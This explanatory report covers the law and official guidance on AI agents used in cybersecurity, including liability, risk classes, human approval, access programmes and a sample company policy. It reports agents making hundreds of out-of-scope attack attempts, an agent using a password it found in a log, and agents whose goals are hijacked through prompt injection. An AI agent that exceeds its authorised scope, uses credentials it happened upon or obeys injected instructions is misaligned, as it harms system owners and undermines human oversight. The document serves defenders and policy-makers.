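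Companies listed in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Under CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, operators of critical infrastructure must report serious incidents within 72 hours. This requirement applies from the date set in CISA's final rule. In Australia, operators of critical infrastructure have 12 hours to report an incident with a significant impact.

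### When an agent leaves its authorised scope

Computer-misuse laws punish people, and most of the offences depend on what a person knew or intended. The main offences in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 require that the person knew the access or act was unauthorised. The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In Germany, unlawful access to protected data is also a crime only if it is intentional.

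A tester who gave an agent a clear scope, and did not expect it to attack a stranger's server, therefore has a reasonable defence to a criminal charge. The defence gets weaker if the tester sees the agent leave the scope and lets it continue. It may also be weaker if the tester knew from earlier runs that the agent often strays. In Yu, Zhang and colleagues' study, agents made 505 out-of-scope attempts under human testers, and after so many it would be hard to call another one unexpected. Courts have had little chance to apply these laws to agents, so it is uncertain how they would treat such a case.

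A company can owe compensation without having committed a crime. If its testing agent damages a server outside the agreed scope, the server's owner could argue that the company was negligent to run the agent without a firewall that enforced the scope. In the United States, some victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop private lawsuits.

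When an agent exceeds its permissions inside its own company, as with the shop's shared disk, it is usually up to the company to deal with it. This changes if the disk belongs to a hosting firm, because permission from the shop's manager doesn't cover systems the shop doesn't own. The rules of engagement for a test therefore need the hosting firm's written agreement too.

### The joint guidance on agents

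On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced guidance that it had written with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian edition comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers government, critical infrastructure and industry, and has separate advice for those who design, develop, deploy and operate agents. It divides the risks into five classes:

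- *Privilege risks* come from giving an agent more access than its task requires. In the agencies' example, a purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's name, so the logs look normal.
- *Design and configuration risks* come from how someone set the system up. A customer-support agent might check permissions only when it starts. If an attacker later takes over one of its components, the agent keeps acting on the old permission.
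- *Behaviour risks* arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted, or follows an instruction it should refuse. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
- *Structural risks* come from connections between agents, tools and data. One agent invents a fact, a second accepts it and a third acts on it.
- *Accountability risks* arise when nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused a mistake, for example because several agents together approved a payment and each kept only part of the record.

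The classes overlap. The shop's agent had a privilege problem because it could read a password in a log, and a behaviour problem because it used that password. The list is more useful for checking a plan for gaps than for assigning blame for an incident.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This advice makes most sense as a limit on what an agent may do alone, although the agencies don't put it that way. In the same publication, they recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were never used for them. They also tell designers to stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from taking on riskier ones by itself. Taken literally, the advice would rule out much of the work that security teams want help with, because logs contain personal data and source code with unrepaired flaws is among a company's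 most sensitive information.

The agencies say that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. A request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it. The agencies suggest that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Joint approval by agents deserves caution, since agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake.

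The agencies kept their main restriction after the summer's break-ins by agents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified on 10 September, still limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

### British and Australian advice since May

Britain's NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which models acted outside their instructions. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the agency wants organisations to ask first how much autonomy a system needs, then work out what could go wrong with its prompts, tools and connections, and choose controls to match. For riskier uses, it recommends a strong sandbox, short-lived credentials, real-time monitoring and a named person responsible for the agent. Operators should be able to halt an agent at once, if necessary by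 cutting its connection to the model. The NCSC also warns against relying only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

The interim advice is less restrictive than the joint guidance, which the NCSC helped write, because it explains how to run higher-risk agents rather than telling organisations to avoid them. But it does not approve every use that has enough controls. In December 2025 the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* described language models as "inherently confusable", meaning that developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but not remove it. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a model. ASD takes the same view of the flaw and recommends controls in the harness, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*.

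ASD has published more detailed advice than the NCSC. Its Information Security Manual is a numbered list of security controls. Separate government policy requires Australian government bodies to apply them, and other organisations can use them voluntarily. ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) added a register of agents that lists each one's owner, purpose, credentials, tools and data. Another new control limits an agent to actions that both it and its user are permitted to take. For example, an agent with access to payroll records should not be able to open them for an intern who lacks that access. This limit would prevent several of the privilege problems described in the joint guidance.

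ASD also tightened an existing control. Organisations used to choose which risky actions an AI application should flag for approval. Now the application should require approval before any "sensitive or high-impact" action, though each organisation still has to decide what counts as high-impact.

ASD published an update on harnesses on 13 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses' impact* (2026). ASD (2026) advises organisations that a good harness with mid-tier models can match the results of the most advanced models. It lists five harnesses, three of them open source: Anthropic's Defending Code Reference Harness, for finding and fixing flaws in one's own code; Cisco's Foundry Security Spec; and OpenHack, from the security firm Hadrian. ASD bases its claim on benchmarks such as CyberGym. The tests by AISLE and by Galea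 Curmi and Wilde support the claim only for some flaws and models.

ASD wants defenders to adopt these tools at least as quickly as attackers do. They can do so while using agents only for low-risk tasks, such as scanning a copy of the code on an isolated machine, where the agent can do little harm. The two pieces of advice conflict once the agent starts installing fixes. Practitioners disagree in the same way about speed and caution.

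ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, applies to tests in which an agent can run code or use credentials, or in which the tester has reduced the model's safeguards. ASD advises testers to rehearse an emergency shutdown and not to rely on prompts to contain an agent. The publication excludes live systems, so a company moving an agent from a test to its own network has to go back to the joint guidance.

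### OWASP's lists and the differences on autonomy

OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, which many developers treat as a standard. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 includes goal hijacking (an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do), misuse of tools, unexpected code execution and people trusting agents too much. An older OWASP list for language models in general includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model too many tools, too many permissions or too much autonomy. ASD uses the same term as a heading for its new controls.

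OWASP's lists help a team think of threats, but following them is voluntary unless a customer's contract requires it. They don't rank the risks for a particular company or give a threshold for letting an agent act alone. The joint guidance recommends OWASP's work for planning, but warns that existing lists may miss some attacks unique to agents.

| Source | How much autonomy | When a person should be involved |
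|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance (ASD and partners) | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only, with more autonomy in stages | Before any high-impact action |
| NCSC's August advice (Mascellino) | No more than the task needs, with regular reassessment | Throughout higher-risk activity, with the power to intervene |
| Information Security Manual (ASD) | No limit on kinds of task, but only the tools and permissions the purpose requires | Before any sensitive or high-impact action |
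| Harness update (ASD) | Fast adoption for finding and fixing flaws | When checking results and acting on them |
| OWASP's agent list | No autonomy that the task doesn't need | Before high-impact actions |

These guidance documents all favour least privilege and some form of human control. None sets numerical limits, such as how many laptops an agent may isolate or how often an automatic check may be wrong. They also contain little about the evidence that people who see too many approval requests start approving dangerous ones, so a company that followed the advice by requiring approval for every action could become less safe.

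Official guidance is also moving towards expanding agents' autonomy gradually. After the Hugging Face break-in, ASD (2026) recommended on 24 July that organisations start with lower-risk uses and extend an agent's autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards improve. On 11 August, in advice that covers individuals, ASD (2026) repeated the stricter rule. Someone at home with no monitoring or security team has good reason to follow that rule, while a company that can test, monitor and stop its agents has more room to extend their autonomy.

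### Access programmes for verified defenders

Providers' safety filters can block defenders along with attackers, as Hugging Face found in July. Access programmes are meant to solve this by checking who the customer is.

Anthropic says its Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models for vulnerability research, penetration testing and red-teaming (simulated attacks) without certain safeguards. Professionals have to apply, and Anthropic decides whom to accept. The programme is separate from Project Glasswing, which had about 50 partners in May. Anthropic also offers its scanning harness and a tool for building threat models to qualifying customers' security teams on request.

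OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. At launch, individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed the least restricted models had to apply separately. OpenAI has also set up a partnership with Australia under the programme. Conditions and models have changed quickly, so a team should check the current terms before planning a project around them.

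A customer in either programme has the provider's permission to use a model but still needs the owner's permission before attacking a system. A verified tester who attacks a server without that permission is in the same legal position as anyone else who does so. The provider can also change the terms or withdraw access, possibly during an incident.

Critics object that such programmes favour large organisations. Glasswing does so by design, since it gives priority to software that many people depend on. Verification is open to more people, but a hospital with one administrator may not have heard of the programmes, and a volunteer maintainer may have no employer to vouch for them. Attackers can use open models without anyone's approval. Anthropic said it restricted its strongest models because no company, itself included, had safeguards good enough to prevent serious misuse. This is a reasonable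 case for the restrictions, but they still put smaller defenders at a disadvantage.

Australian officials say most organisations don't need frontier AI models. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* quotes government advice that agencies can "stay protected" without them, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) says the same about companies. ASD consulted Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft on its harness update, but its conclusion does little to help them sell their most expensive models.

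The reply is strong for everyday defence, because old passwords and missing updates still let many attackers in, and cheaper models can find many flaws. It is weaker for confirming that a flaw is exploitable, because a good harness doesn't help if the provider's filters block the work, as they did with GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym. Small defenders also benefit when Glasswing partners fix widely used software, if they install the updates. A small team that expects to handle exploits or malware should apply for verification in advance and keep an open model ready in case the provider refuses.

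### A policy for a mid-sized company

Lindner Thermik is a fictional German company with 200 employees. It makes internet-connected thermostats, sells them across the EU and has a security team of four. The company falls under the German law that implements NIS2 because of its size and industry, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers its thermostats. The British and Australian texts have no legal force in Germany, but the company uses them because they are more specific than the law.

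In the policy below, "required" means required by a law or contract that applies to Lindner Thermik. A company elsewhere would need its own lawyer to check the list. The only rule without an outside source lets the company's agent isolate up to three laptops without approval. Lindner Thermik accepts this because any employee can get a laptop reconnected within minutes, though a strict reading of the joint guidance might not allow it.

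| Rule | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The board approves and oversees our security measures, including those for agents. | NIS2, as German law applies it. ASD's *ISM March 2026 changes* (2026) recommends board accountability for AI in particular. | Required for security, advised for AI |
| Each agent has its own identity, a named owner and an entry in our register. | Information Security Manual (ASD) | Advised |
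| Agents run code unsupervised only on isolated machines that hold no customer data and no passwords for live systems. | Adapted from the NCSC's August advice (Mascellino) | Advised |
| A person approves any action on a live system that is sensitive or hard to undo, and any deletion of logs. | Joint guidance (ASD) and Information Security Manual (ASD) | Advised |
| The alert agent may isolate up to three staff laptops by itself, but never a server. | Our own decision | Neither |
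| Nothing an agent reads from outside may change its permissions or skip an approval. | Information Security Manual (ASD) | Advised |
| We log every tool call where agents can't alter the record, and keep backups that nobody can change or delete until they expire. | Joint guidance (ASD) and Information Security Manual (ASD) | Advised |
| Whoever is on duty may halt any agent and cut its network. We rehearse this twice a year. | NCSC's August advice (Mascellino). The interval is our own. | Advised |
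| We test only systems whose owners have agreed in writing, and stop the agent the first time it leaves them. | German Criminal Code for permission. The stopping rule is our own. | Permission required |
| We send personal data to a hosted model only under a data-processing contract. | GDPR | Required |
| We use restricted models only from approved accounts and for the work we described to the provider. | The provider's terms | Required by contract |
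| If an attacker is exploiting a flaw in our thermostats, we warn the authorities within 24 hours of finding out. | Cyber Resilience Act | Required since 11 September 2026 |
| We report a significant incident within 24 hours, even if our own agent caused it. | NIS2, as German law applies it | Required |
| We report a personal-data breach within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and record it either way. | GDPR | Required |
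| We check flaws that a model finds in open-source components, then tell the maintainers and share any fix. | Cyber Resilience Act for telling maintainers and sharing fixes. The check is our own. | Required from 11 December 2027, our own choice until then |
| No product ships with a known exploitable vulnerability, so someone reviews the model's serious findings before each release. | Cyber Resilience Act for the ban. The review is our own. | Ban required from 11 December 2027 |
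| The head of security reviews this policy every six months and when the NCSC publishes its formal guidance. | NCSC's August advice on regular reassessment (Mascellino). The interval is our own. | Advised |
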